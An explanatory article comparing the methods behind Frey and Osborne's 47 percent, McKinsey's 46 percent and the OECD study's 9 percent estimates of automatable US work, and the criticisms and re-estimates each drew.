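# Why estimates of automatable work differ: Michael Chui and McKinsey, Frey and Osborne, and the OECD study

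## 2013: How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent

Economists and computer scientists have tried for more than a decade to estimate how much of people's current work machines could do, and three estimates for the United States dominate the discussion. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk in a 2016 study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2017, Michael Chui and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, estimated that existing technology could automate activities that take up 46 percent of US working time, but fewer than 5 percent of entire occupations.

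All three figures describe the same economy within a few years. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent and the OECD study's 9 percent both count workers above the same 70 percent cut-off for automation risk. The first figure is about five times the second, although the OECD study started from Frey and Osborne's ratings. McKinsey's 46 percent is close to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, but it measures a share of working time rather than a share of workers.

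An occupation is a category of work in official statistics, such as retail salesperson. A job is one worker's position, and a task is a piece of work that a worker does. Two people in the same occupation can have jobs made up of rather different tasks. A work activity is a component of an occupation, such as processing a sale, and the same activity can appear in many occupations. The US Labor Department describes occupations, tasks and work activities in a database called O\*NET. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, count roughly 20,000 tasks in it, each specific to one occupation, and 2,067 detailed work activities that group similar tasks. O\*NET also rates occupations on a common list of skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge, so even very different occupations can be compared.

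The three studies estimate automatability, meaning how far machines could do the work on technical grounds alone. This differs from job loss, because a machine that works may still cost too much, break a regulation or put customers off. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of US physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with human labour on cost in only 0.3 percent of job tasks. Many readers of the 47 percent figure have missed this distinction. *Oops* (2022), from the US think tank ITIF, took the figure as an estimate that 47 percent of jobs "would likely be eliminated" within 20 years, and faulted it because the losses had not come. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, had already protested that their study "wasn't even a prediction".

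### Seventy labels and nine ratings

Frey and Osborne wanted to cover technology that few employers had yet installed, so past employment data could not show them which occupations it would affect. They borrowed from research on offshoring, the moving of work abroad. The economist Alan Blinder had read O\*NET's descriptions and given each occupation a subjective score, while others had used formulas to rank occupations from O\*NET's ratings. Frey and Osborne objected that other people often cannot replicate subjective scores, and that the formulas had produced odd results, with lawyers and judges among the easiest occupations to offshore and data entry keyers among the hardest. They combined the two approaches by having people judge a small set of occupations and using an algorithm to extend those judgements to the rest.

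Frey and Osborne took the 2010 version of O\*NET, merged its 903 occupations to fit the official classification, and dropped those without data. That left 702 occupations with 138.44 million workers, about 97 percent of US employment.

Frey and Osborne then labelled 70 of the 702 occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They read O\*NET's job description and task list for each occupation and asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. They labelled an occupation 1 if machines could do all its tasks, simplified if necessary, and 0 otherwise. In *Behind the headline number*, the Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019) count 37 occupations labelled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers,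 paralegals and accountants. The 33 labelled 0 include surgeons, clergy, economists, waiters and hotel maids.

The algorithm also needed something to measure all 702 occupations by. Frey and Osborne argued that machines could already do almost any task for which someone gathered enough data, apart from three kinds. Perception and manipulation tasks require a worker to find and handle irregular objects, often in cluttered places such as homes. In creative tasks, they thought, producing novelty is fairly easy and the difficulty lies in telling a program which novelties have value. Social tasks call for recognising human emotion and responding to it sensibly. They expected these bottlenecks to hold for another decade or two. (By 2026, Anthropic estimated, about 80 percent of job tasks by working time were exposed to language models or robots.)

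They picked nine O\*NET ratings, the bottleneck variables, to represent the three kinds. Eight of them measure the level of ability an occupation demands. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and performing open-heart surgery is high. The ninth measures how often people work in cramped spaces. The table gives each variable's mean among the occupations the algorithm later classified as low, medium and high risk.

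| Bottleneck | O\*NET variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
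| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

### From labels to probabilities

The nine ratings place every occupation at a point in a nine-dimensional space, where occupations with similar demands lie close together. Seventy of the points are labelled 1 or 0. A classifier is an algorithm that learns from labelled points how likely it is that a new point should be labelled 1. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *f*, and turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 0.85 gives 0.7. Because the weights are the same for every occupation, a higher originality rating must move the probability in the same direction for all of them.

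Frey and Osborne's preferred classifier, a Gaussian process, keeps the formula but drops the fixed weights. It starts with a probability distribution over possible functions *f*, under which neighbouring points tend to have similar scores, and then shifts probability towards the functions that fit the 70 labels. An unlabelled occupation therefore gets its score mainly from the labelled occupations it resembles, and one that resembles none of them gets a score closer to 0.5. The relationship can also be nonlinear, so that negotiation, for example, might matter only where social perceptiveness is already high.

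Frey and Osborne treated their own labels as noisy measurements and had the classifier score the 70 labelled occupations as well as the other 632. Its scores mostly matched the labels. Of the 37 occupations labelled 1, seven scored below 0.7, including surveyors at 0.38. Of the 33 labelled 0, two scored above 0.7, including waiters at 0.94. Osborne and Frey later presented this as the algorithm correcting the experts, and cited the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof. This is weak evidence, because one chain shows only that a restaurant can do without table service, not that a machine can do everything a waiter does.

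Finally, Frey and Osborne sorted the occupations by their probability of automation. Those at 0.7 or above were high risk, those below 0.3 were low risk, and the rest were medium risk. High-risk occupations employed 47 percent of US workers, or about 65 million people. Low-risk occupations employed 33 percent and medium-risk occupations 19 percent (the shares don't add up to 100 because of rounding). The high-risk group includes most transport and logistics workers, the bulk of office support and production workers and, to Frey and Osborne's surprise, many people in sales, services and construction. Jobs in management, teaching, health care and engineering are mostly low risk. Pay and education both decline as the probability rises.

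The 0.7 is a probability that a whole occupation is automatable, not the share of its tasks that machines could do. Retail salespersons score 0.92, which means that the model gives their occupation a 92 percent chance of being automatable. Under the labelling rule, an occupation in which machines could do nine tasks out of ten, but not the tenth, should get a 0.

The cut-off also means that either all of an occupation's workers count or none do. The 47 percent includes every tire repairer, at 0.70, but no delivery drivers or hotel maids, both at 0.69. Nothing in the method justifies choosing 0.7 over another cut-off, and the choice changes the result considerably. Using employment figures that leave out the self-employed, Coelli and Borland calculated a share of 64.2 percent with a cut-off of 0.5, 48.2 percent with 0.7 and 31.2 percent with 0.9.

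### What the validation tested

To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne randomly split the 70 labelled occupations in half, trained it on one half and used it to predict the labels of the other. They repeated this a hundred times and measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one labelled 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The Gaussian process averaged 0.894, against 0.827 for the linear model.

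That is a good result, but the classifier was tested against the authors' own labels. The test shows that those labels follow a pattern that a classifier can find in the nine ratings. If the researchers had consistently overrated what computers could do with desk work, the classifier would have learned to overrate it too, and would have scored just as well. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that nobody has a gold standard of occupations actually at risk to check such a classifier against.

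The test bears on another oddity, too. The scores cluster near 0 and 1, with fewer in the middle, and Frey and Osborne read this as two future waves of automation with a "technological plateau" between them. Coelli and Borland think it far more likely that the clusters are an artefact of fitting this type of model to labels split about evenly between yes and no. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, have some evidence for that view. They asked 35 Austrian experts yes-or-no questions about 100 occupations. When they modelled the experts' consensus as a plain yes or no, the predictions piled up at the extremes; when they modelled the average answer, the predictions bunched in the middle and few workers were at high risk, although the ranking of broad occupational groups barely changed. Osborne and Frey reply that their clusters reflect a confident model, and that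 its AUC justifies the confidence. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can sort occupations well and still exaggerate the distance between them. (The Gaussian process also beat the linear model on log-likelihood, a measure that does penalise misplaced confidence, though again only against the hand labels.)

### Limits the authors stated

Frey and Osborne were fairly explicit about what they had left out. Their horizon was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They used the 2010 mix of jobs, considered only machines substituting for people, and made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They did not model future wages or the price of equipment, though cheap labour can make a working machine unprofitable. They also left out regulation and public resistance, noting that California and Nevada were still changing their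 laws to allow driverless cars. Because each occupation had a single set of ratings, they could not capture differences between jobs within an occupation, or cases where a machine takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others.

Elsewhere, Frey and Osborne use looser wording, which gave some encouragement to people who took the 47 percent for a forecast. They suggest reading the probability scale as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations likely to be automated "relatively soon". Their method does not support this reading. The labelling question was about equipment that was state of the art at the time, and a score of 0.9 expresses confidence in the answer, which has no obvious connection to a date.

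### The dispute over the labels

Coelli and Borland object mainly to the 70 judgements made in the first step, which all the later steps extend. Accountants and auditors, for example, were labelled 1, although O\*NET's list for them includes interviewing workers, advising management on operations and judging whether employees understand the organisation's objectives. Coelli and Borland doubt that anyone who had read the list closely would have called all of it automatable. (Language models have since made some of these tasks look easier to automate, but the question was about 2013.) They also object to the phrase about big data because it let the labellers assume that the information was already available. Collecting it is often part of the work, and 12 of 13 non-routine cognitive occupations labelled automatable have average or higher O\*NET ratings for getting information. Finally, they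 suspect that technologists overrate technology, a risk that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also raises for expert-based estimates in general.

Another criticism is that if dexterity holds machines back, occupations that demand a lot of it should have low scores, but the table above shows average manual dexterity rising from 22 in the low-risk group to 36 in the high-risk group. Coelli and Borland trace this to the labels, which show no clear relation to any of the three perception and manipulation variables individually. The criticism is weaker than it looks, because manual occupations also tend to need little negotiation or originality, and that alone would raise their scores. When Coelli and Borland put all nine variables into one simple model of the labels, manual dexterity and cramped spaces made a label of 1 less likely, but finger dexterity made it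 more likely.

Frey and Osborne argue that they labelled only the occupations they were surest about, a tenth of the total, and that the O\*NET ratings would correct mistakes. They add that the classifier did well on a hundred different halves of the data, so small changes to the labelled set should not matter much. This argument addresses stray errors better than it addresses a bias shared across the labels. Accountants, for example, counted as a sure case under Frey and Osborne's own rule, and the classifier still gave them a 0.94 probability of automation.

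In early 2017, Walsh asked much larger groups about the same 70 occupations. On average, 101 robotics experts rated 29.0 of them as at risk within two decades and 200 AI experts rated 31.1 as at risk, compared with 37 in the original labels. Readers of a news website, most of them presumably not experts, averaged 36.5. The workshop's labels were closer to lay opinion than to that of the wider field, though both groups of experts still rated more than 40 percent of the occupations as at risk. The comparison is rough because Walsh's question specified a time span and the original did not. Walsh did not rerun the classifier on the new answers, so the survey does not provide a corrected version of the 47 percent.

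Osborne's later work stopped classifying whole occupations as automatable or not. Duckworth and colleagues asked 156 experts to rate individual tasks on a four-step scale from not automatable today to completely automatable today, and collected 4,599 ratings. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) polled workers instead of technologists, with a survey pool covering 11,536 O\*NET tasks.

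## 2015 to 2017: How Chui and his colleagues measured work activities

Frey and Osborne's classifier gave each occupation a single probability of automation. James Manyika, Michael Chui and Mehdi Miremadi led a team at the McKinsey Global Institute that divided occupations into work activities and judged each activity separately. According to the interview series CXOTalk, Chui is a partner at the institute and leads its research on big data, collaboration technology and the internet of things.

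In November 2015 Chui, Manyika and Miremadi published interim results in the McKinsey Quarterly article *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*. They argued that "a focus on occupations is misleading", because employers would automate some of an occupation's activities and reorganise the rest, as banks did with tellers' work after cash machines arrived. A mortgage-loan officer, for example, would spend less time on routine paperwork and more on unusual cases and advice, and process more loans.

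The article estimated that employers could adapt already demonstrated technology to automate 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do. If software reached median human performance at understanding language, another 13 percent would become automatable, for a total of 58 percent. The full report, *A future that works*, followed in January 2017 and put the US figure at 46 percent of working time.

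### From occupations to capabilities

The 2017 report covers about 800 occupations and just over 2,000 activities. In McKinsey slides that share the report's title, *A future that works*, Kane (2017) gives the example of a retail salesperson, whose activities include greeting customers, answering questions about products, demonstrating product features, processing sales and cleaning the work area. Many of these activities are also part of other occupations, so the team could judge an activity once and reuse the result.

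Chui and his colleagues judged activities by 18 capabilities. Four are physical (fine motor skills, gross motor skills, navigation, and mobility), and three are sensing, reasoning about, and responding to emotion. Two are understanding and producing language, and one is sensory perception. The other eight are cognitive and range from retrieving information to creativity. They scored each activity from 0 to 3 on how much of each capability it demands.

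Rating 2,000 activities on 18 capabilities produced 36,000 scores. An algorithm assigned the scores by matching keywords to the activities' titles, and the team then adjusted the results by hand. The team also adjusted the required capability levels for occupations with unpredictable settings, since a machine can carry a box across a warehouse more easily than across a building site.

Next they compared the demands with what demonstrated technology could do. An activity counts as automatable only if machines meet the required level on every capability it needs. Processing a sale mostly takes recognising an item and retrieving its price, while demonstrating a product can also involve handling it, talking about it and noticing whether the customer has lost interest. Frey and Osborne labelled whole occupations as automatable or not, whereas McKinsey labelled individual activities, so an occupation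 could come out as partly automatable.

Finally, the team estimated the hours workers spend on each activity from O\*NET's scores for how often they do it. They used the curve *y* = *kx*^3.89, where *x* is the frequency score, *y* is the hours and *k* is a constant. Doubling the score multiplies the hours by 2^3.89, or about 15. In an invented example, a salesperson has a frequency score of 6 for processing sales and 3 for cleaning. The curve gives processing sales about 15 times as many hours as cleaning. If those were the only two activities, processing sales would take up 94 percent of the job. A steep curve makes some sense, because O\*NET's frequency scale goes from yearly or less to hourly or more in only seven steps.

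An occupation's technical automation potential is the share of its working hours spent on automatable activities. The national figure is the share of all working hours in the country spent on those activities.

### Rebuilding the 46 percent

McKinsey sorted the activities into seven categories. Each category's contribution to the US total, in percentage points, is its share of working time multiplied by the share of that time that machines could take over.

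| Category of activity | Share of US working time (%) | Automatable part (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing people | 7 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Applying expertise | 14 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Dealing with customers and others | 16 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 12 | 26 | 3.1 |
| Collecting data | 17 | 64 | 10.9 |
| Processing data | 16 | 69 | 11.0 |
| Physical work in predictable settings | 18 | 81 | 14.6 |
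| All activities | 100 | | 46.0 |

The last three categories supply 36.5 of the 46 points and take up 51 percent of US working time. McKinsey Global Institute's *Harnessing automation for a future that works*, a summary of the report, also gives the 51 percent figure. It includes work in these categories that machines could not yet do, so it is not the automatable share.

Collecting and processing data contribute almost 22 points, considerably more than predictable physical work, so the total depends on offices at least as much as on factories. The mix of activities also explains most of the variation between industries. In Kane's slides, accommodation and food services, which involve a lot of predictable physical work, have an automation potential of 73 percent, compared with 27 percent for educational services.

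The report's global estimate of automatable work is 49 percent of working time, based on 46 countries with about 80 percent of the world's labour force.

Kane also shows how the potential varies across 820 US occupations. It is above 10 percent in 91 percent of them and above 30 percent in 62 percent, which is the source of McKinsey's statement that about 60 percent of occupations could have at least 30 percent of their activities automated. At thresholds of 50, 70 and 90 percent of working time, the share of occupations falls to 42, 26 and 8 percent. Only 1 percent, roughly eight occupations, reach 100 percent, so McKinsey's "less than 5 percent" is cautious. The examples with the highest potential include sewing machine operators, and those with the lowest are psychiatrists and legislators.

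That curve could support either an alarming headline or a reassuring one. It also allows a rough check on the 46 percent. Assuming that occupations are spread evenly between one threshold and the next, the average potential of the 820 occupations is also about 46 percent when each counts equally, regardless of size. The US total therefore doesn't seem to depend on a few very large occupations.

### Why 46 and 47 percent do not agree

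McKinsey's 46 percent is the share of working hours spent on tasks that already demonstrated technology could do, while Frey and Osborne's 47 percent is the share of workers in high-risk occupations. One figure could therefore rise a lot without the other changing.

Suppose an economy has four occupations of equal size, all working the same hours, and machines could do 90, 60, 30 and 5 percent of the work in them. Suppose also that a panel judges each occupation as a whole, allowing for the harder tasks to be simplified, and labels the first two automatable.

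| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Working time that machines could take over | 46% |
| Occupations that are fully automatable | 0% |
| Occupations with at least 30 percent of their time automatable | 75% |
| Workers in occupations with a "yes" label | 50% |

The 46 and 50 percent figures are close only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If the panel changed its mind about the second occupation, only the 50 percent figure would change, falling to 25 percent. If machines could do 25 percent of the fourth occupation instead of 5 percent, only the 46 percent figure would change, rising to 51 percent.

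Frey and Osborne assessed entire occupations, so their 47 percent is more comparable to McKinsey's count of fully automatable occupations. Those two figures are very far apart, partly because Frey and Osborne counted workers and McKinsey counted occupations. Timing may also explain part of the gap, although Frey and Osborne also considered state-of-the-art equipment when they labelled occupations.

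The rest probably comes from how each study decided whether machines could do all of an occupation's work. Frey and Osborne's labellers gave one overall answer for an occupation. McKinsey's method requires every activity to be judged automatable separately, which becomes less likely the more activities there are. If an occupation has 20 activities and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being judged automatable, the chance that all 20 are is about 12 percent.

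McKinsey's check is the better test of whether machines could literally do all of an occupation. With it, it would be hard to label accountants fully automatable because of their bookkeeping while overlooking their interviews, which is roughly the mistake Coelli and Borland think Frey and Osborne made. But the check can be too strict, because an employer may not need a machine to do everything the worker did. For example, the airport check-in kiosks described at the start of the 2015 article replace part of an agent's work by having passengers do it.

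A table in the 2017 report compares its results with those of other studies, but it wrongly gives Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as a share of occupations instead of a share of employment. Because "fewer than 5 percent" is a share of occupations, readers of the table could mistake the two figures for conflicting estimates of the same quantity. Fortune (2023) correctly gave Frey and Osborne's figure as "47% of U.S. jobs".

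### Pay and dates

McKinsey also found a much weaker link between low pay and automatability than Frey and Osborne had. Differences in pay accounted for 19 percent of the variation in technical automation potential between occupations (an r-squared of 0.19).

This is partly because McKinsey counts fractions of occupations. The McKinsey Quarterly article estimates that existing technology could take over activities that fill more than 20 percent of a chief executive's time, such as analysing reports, preparing staff assignments and reviewing status updates. McKinsey's total includes those hours, whereas a chief executive should get a 0 under Frey and Osborne's rule. At the other end of the pay scale, home health aides, landscapers and maintenance workers have low potential for automation because so much of their work is physical and unpredictable. Frey and Osborne's choice of ratings probably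 widens the difference, since the ratings include originality, negotiation and persuasion, which well-paid occupations tend to demand.

Frey and Osborne had offered "a decade or two" for the technology and no estimate of adoption. McKinsey modelled technology and adoption separately, each with an early and a late scenario. Half of today's work activities could be automated by 2055, according to the McKinsey Global Institute summary, or up to 20 years earlier or later. Even the earliest date, 2035, falls after Frey and Osborne's two decades. The two timelines are compatible because employers can take a long time to adopt a machine that already works. McKinsey's reasons for this include the cost of the technology, the price and supply of labour, benefits beyond savings on wages, regulation and public acceptance.

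These scenarios are not forecasts of job losses. McKinsey estimated that automation could add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points a year to global productivity growth, assuming that "people displaced by automation will find other employment". The estimate therefore can't be used as evidence that they will. In the summary, McKinsey defends the assumption by arguing that the move out of farming in the twentieth century was of a similar size and did not cause long-term mass unemployment, but concedes that nobody can say definitively whether this time will be different. Chui and his colleagues were also cautious in the subtitle of their 2015 article, where they expected many jobs to be redefined rather than eliminated, "at least in the short term".

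### How far to trust the scores

Chui has not claimed much precision for this kind of work, calling the methodology "almost certainly precisely wrong, but hopefully directionally correct" in an article carried by the NZ Herald. Some of the errors should cancel out across more than 2,000 activities, but others would make the total too high or too low.

Keyword scoring produces both kinds of error. A title such as "answer questions about products and services" gives little indication of how hard the questions are, and they are presumably harder in a pharmacy than in a shoe shop. Under the every-capability rule, one wrong score can change the result for a whole activity. If an activity needs six capabilities and each score has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong score is about 26 percent. Still, some of these mistakes will make an activity look too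 easy and others too hard, so over thousands of activities they will partly cancel out.

Misjudging what machines can do is more serious, because there are only 18 capabilities and each judgement affects every activity that needs the capability. In the 2015 article, raising language understanding to the median human level, with everything else unchanged, increases the total from 45 to 58 percent. A team that rated the software of 2015 somewhat more generously could therefore have reported well above 45 percent from the same activities and hours. A bias shared by Frey and Osborne's labellers would spread in the same way, but McKinsey's method lets researchers see which judgement is responsible and change it when the technology improves.

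The hours are also estimates. With an exponent of 3.89, a frequency score that is 10 percent too high gives 45 percent too many hours. A more basic problem is that frequency doesn't measure duration. A cashier may take a hundred payments a day at half a minute each, while a manager may spend a day each month on one budget. If short, frequent activities also tend to be easier to automate, as taking payments is, the curve will overstate their hours and the 46 percent will be too high. The size of this effect is hard to estimate without a record of how people spend their hours.

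The hardest assumption to defend is that activities can be separated, so that an hour of automatable work is an hour for which the employer no longer needs a person. The first paragraph of the 2015 article contains a counterexample, though the article presents it as evidence of how far automation has come. On many flights, pilots actively steer for just three to seven minutes, and the autopilot guides the aircraft the rest of the way. Airlines still pay pilots for the whole flight, because someone has to watch the autopilot and take over if it fails. Similarly, a shop salesperson who no longer processes sales may still have to be there to greet customers and answer questions whenever they come in.

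Reorganising work can loosen these ties. The mortgage-loan officer's paperwork, for example, doesn't have to happen at the same time as the advice. How much the ties loosen depends on the whole process, which a list of activities leaves out. McKinsey later acknowledged something like this when it described its earlier studies as examining individual activities and added an analysis of entire workflows in its 2025 report.

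McKinsey's method, like Frey and Osborne's, treats everyone in an occupation alike. It assigns the same mix of activities to a salesperson who spends the day advising couples on kitchens and to one who mostly stands at a till. The OECD study, published between McKinsey's article and its full report, was meant to capture such differences by using workers' own accounts of what they did.

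## 2016 to 2018: How the OECD study got 9 percent from the same ratings

Frey and Osborne had given everyone in an occupation the same score. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), the ZEW economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn argued that researchers should rate jobs instead, because people in the same occupation often do quite different things. They pointed to research on earlier computerisation, when most of the adjustment came from people changing what they did within their occupations rather than from some occupations shrinking while others grew.

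They also wanted better international comparisons. Other researchers had applied Frey and Osborne's scores to occupations in other countries, and had put about 35 percent of Finnish jobs and 59 percent of German jobs at high risk. To do this, they had to assume that a German clerk does the same work as an American one. The OECD, which commissioned the study, had data that didn't require this assumption, because its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) asks individual workers in many countries what they do at work.

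### From occupation scores to job scores

PIAAC respondents report how often they do things such as selling, negotiating, reading manuals or working with their hands. Arntz and colleagues converted the answers into shares of working time. A daily task counts as 1 and rarer tasks count for less, down to 1/30 for tasks done less than once a month. Each task's share is its value divided by the sum of that worker's values. The conversion has the same weakness as McKinsey's curve, since a daily task can take five minutes or all day.

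The next problem was to attach Frey and Osborne's scores to these workers. The scores cover 702 occupations, but the PIAAC data gave only two-digit occupation codes, which stand for broad groups such as sales workers. Each American in the survey therefore had several candidate scores, and nobody knew which was the right one. Arntz and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They gave all of a worker's candidate scores equal weight. With five candidates, each counted for a fifth.
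2. They ran a regression of the scores on about 25 reported tasks, and also on gender, age, education, test results, income, sector, firm size and some other characteristics. It uses the same logistic formula as Frey and Osborne's classifiers, but the outcome is a score between 0 and 100 percent instead of a yes or no.
3. The regression produced one predicted score for each worker. They then gave more weight to the candidates near that prediction and less to the others.
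4. They repeated the second and third steps until the weights stopped changing.

Suppose a worker has candidate scores of 90 and 40 percent, and the regression predicts 80 percent for someone with that worker's tasks and characteristics. The next regression then gives more weight to the 90 and less to the 40. After the last regression, the worker's job gets the predicted score rather than one of the candidates. A job with a predicted score of at least 70 percent counts as high risk.

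Arntz and colleagues call this a task-based approach, but they did not judge whether machines could do each task, as McKinsey's team did for some 2,000 activities. Their regression estimates which tasks go with high scores from Frey and Osborne. Selling, for example, raises a job's predicted automatability, presumably because Frey and Osborne had given many sales occupations high scores. The 9 percent therefore depends on Frey and Osborne's judgments about technology, and if they were wrong about sales or accounting, the OECD study is wrong in the same direction.

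### The results

Arntz and colleagues found that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both in the US and on average across 21 countries. The share ranged from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria. When they gave everyone in PIAAC the scores for their occupational group, most US jobs clustered near the two ends of the scale, as in Frey and Osborne's results. With the predicted scores, both clusters moved towards the middle.

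The OECD study applied the formula it had estimated for the United States to the other countries, so workers who give the same answers get the same score everywhere, and countries differ only because their workers' answers differ. Austria's share is 3.2 percentage points above the American one. Austrians do less automatable work than Americans with the same level of education, which lowers the Austrian share by 2.2 points, but more of them have low or medium qualifications, which raises it by 5.5 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

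In the United States, 44 percent of workers with only a lower secondary education are at high risk, compared with at most 1 percent of those with university degrees. The method partly produces this contrast, because the regression uses education, among other variables, to predict the scores. Like Frey and Osborne, Arntz and colleagues warned against reading these shares as job losses, partly because workers can switch to other tasks and new technology also creates jobs.

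To show why the figure had fallen so far, they looked at two occupations in another US survey, the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, which has detailed occupation codes. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a score of 98 percent, but only 24 percent of them worked with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a score of 92 percent, but only 4 percent worked with neither.

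The clerks are a good example of variation within an occupation, but the salespeople are not. If 96 percent of salespeople deal with other people, they are nearly all alike in this respect, so the objection is that Frey and Osborne overestimated how automatable the whole occupation is. It is also unclear how much personal contact protects a job, since cashiers see customers all day and shops still install self-checkouts. In the study's regression, cooperating with others has almost no effect on the predicted automatability score, while time spent influencing people lowers it a lot.

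### Real variation or a side effect of the regression?

Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop to real differences between jobs. A rival explanation is that regression predictions cluster near the average, so few reach the 70 percent threshold for high risk. Suppose half of all workers are in an occupation with a score of 95 percent, half are in one with a score of 35 percent, and the survey answers don't distinguish the two groups. The best prediction for every worker is then the average, 65 percent, and the high-risk share falls from half to zero without any new information about the workers' jobs. The actual procedure uses dozens of variables and can distinguish many workers, but the same effect occurs to a lesser degree whenever the variables predict the scores imperfectly.

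Variation among jobs within an occupation does not seem to explain the whole difference. If an occupation's score is the average for its jobs, then in an occupation that scores 90 percent, at most a third of the jobs can fall below 70 percent, the cut-off for high risk, even if all the others are at 100. By Coelli and Borland's count, occupations that score 90 percent or more employ 31 percent of US workers. At least two-thirds of those workers, or about 21 percent of all US workers, would therefore remain at high risk however much their jobs differed. Variation would also lift some jobs in safer occupations above the cut-off. For the estimate to fall to 9 percent, either Frey and Osborne's scores must be too high even as averages, or the OECD study's method must be lowering the predictions. Arntz and colleagues believe that the scores are too high, but they can't show this with a regression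 on those same scores.

Crowding also explains only part of the difference. Regressions of this type always reproduce the average of the scores they start from, which is why the average stays at 65 percent in the example with two groups. But the average predicted score for US jobs in the OECD study is 38 percent, while Coelli and Borland's shares at different cut-offs imply that Frey and Osborne's average was at least 48 percent. This difference of at least ten points probably comes from the matching, which starts by giving candidate scores equal weights. An occupation with very few workers therefore initially counts as much as retail sales if both are in the same broad group.

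Arntz and colleagues tested their explanation a year later. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) reports that the high-risk share of US jobs falls from 38 to 9 percent when the estimate accounts for the range of tasks within occupations. *Digitalization and the Future of Work* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2019) describes the method. They kept the regression and the PIAAC data, and got 38 percent when they gave every worker the median task profile of their occupation and 9 percent when they used individual task profiles. They concluded that data and method explain only the drop from 47 to 38 percent, and that variation between jobs within occupations explains the rest.

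This is their best evidence, and it shows that the regression can predict scores above 70 percent. But medians can make an occupation look more routine than any job in it. Imagine five clerks who each spend 80 percent of their time keeping records and 20 percent on a different harder task, such as training colleagues or negotiating with suppliers. Only one clerk does each harder task, so its median is zero. The median profile therefore contains only record-keeping, although every clerk does some harder work. Averages would have kept the full 20 percent. Frey and Osborne's labellers read whole task lists, not median profiles, so the drop from 38 to 9 percent may do little to explain how their 47 percent came about.

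The Austrian study by Stephany and Lorenz, with Jan Kluge, separates the two explanations more directly, using its own experts' answers. A yes-or-no model using individual workers' tasks put 45 percent of Austrian workers at high risk. A model of the experts' average answers, using the same kind of task data, put 12 percent at high risk, or 20 percent when given the median tasks for each occupation instead. Changing the type of model lowered the share by 33 percentage points, and using individual tasks rather than occupational medians lowered it by 8.

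The comparison with the OECD study is inexact because the Austrian experts' average answers were often moderate, whereas Arntz and colleagues started from scores that were mostly near 0 or 100 percent. The yes-or-no result also depends heavily on which occupations the model includes. It is 45 percent when at least 75 percent of the experts must agree on an occupation for it to be included, 57 percent when 90 percent must agree, and 24 percent when only 50 percent must. Stephany and Lorenz consider the lower estimates more plausible, partly because the model of average answers was somewhat better at predicting occupations outside its sample.

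### Two re-estimates from the same survey

For PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth of the accounting and consulting firm began by reproducing the OECD study's distribution of scores. They then reran the procedure with different sets of predictors. As the predictions of Frey and Osborne's scores improved, the distribution moved back towards the two peaks and more jobs passed 70 percent. They concluded that the low share was "an artefact of their predictive model". With their own machine-learning algorithm, they put 38 percent of US jobs at high risk. (This has nothing to do with the 38 percent in the 2017 test, which came from median task profiles.)

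| Country | Jobs at high risk, Arntz and colleagues (%) | Jobs at high risk, PwC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 30 |
| United States | 9 | 38 |
| Japan | 7 | 21 |

The change of algorithm roughly triples or quadruples the figures and moves the United States from third place to first. The 9 percent therefore depends heavily on the algorithm, but this doesn't make PwC's 38 percent more accurate. Both models are fitted to scores that are the same for everyone in an occupation. A perfect model would identify each worker's occupation from the survey answers and return Frey and Osborne's score for it, which would erase every difference between jobs in the same occupation. Better predictions of these scores therefore move the estimate towards Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, even if that figure is wrong.

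In March 2018 the OECD published a second study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*. It again estimated the risk for individual jobs from PIAAC, but with finer occupation codes and survey questions closer to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. According to Arntz and colleagues, Nedelkoska and Quintini distinguished 440 occupations and used only the 70 hand labels, not the 702 scores that Frey and Osborne's classifier produced from them. They estimated the model on Canadian data, as Stephany and Lorenz explain, and applied it to the other countries. They put 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries at high risk, and 10 percent in the United States.

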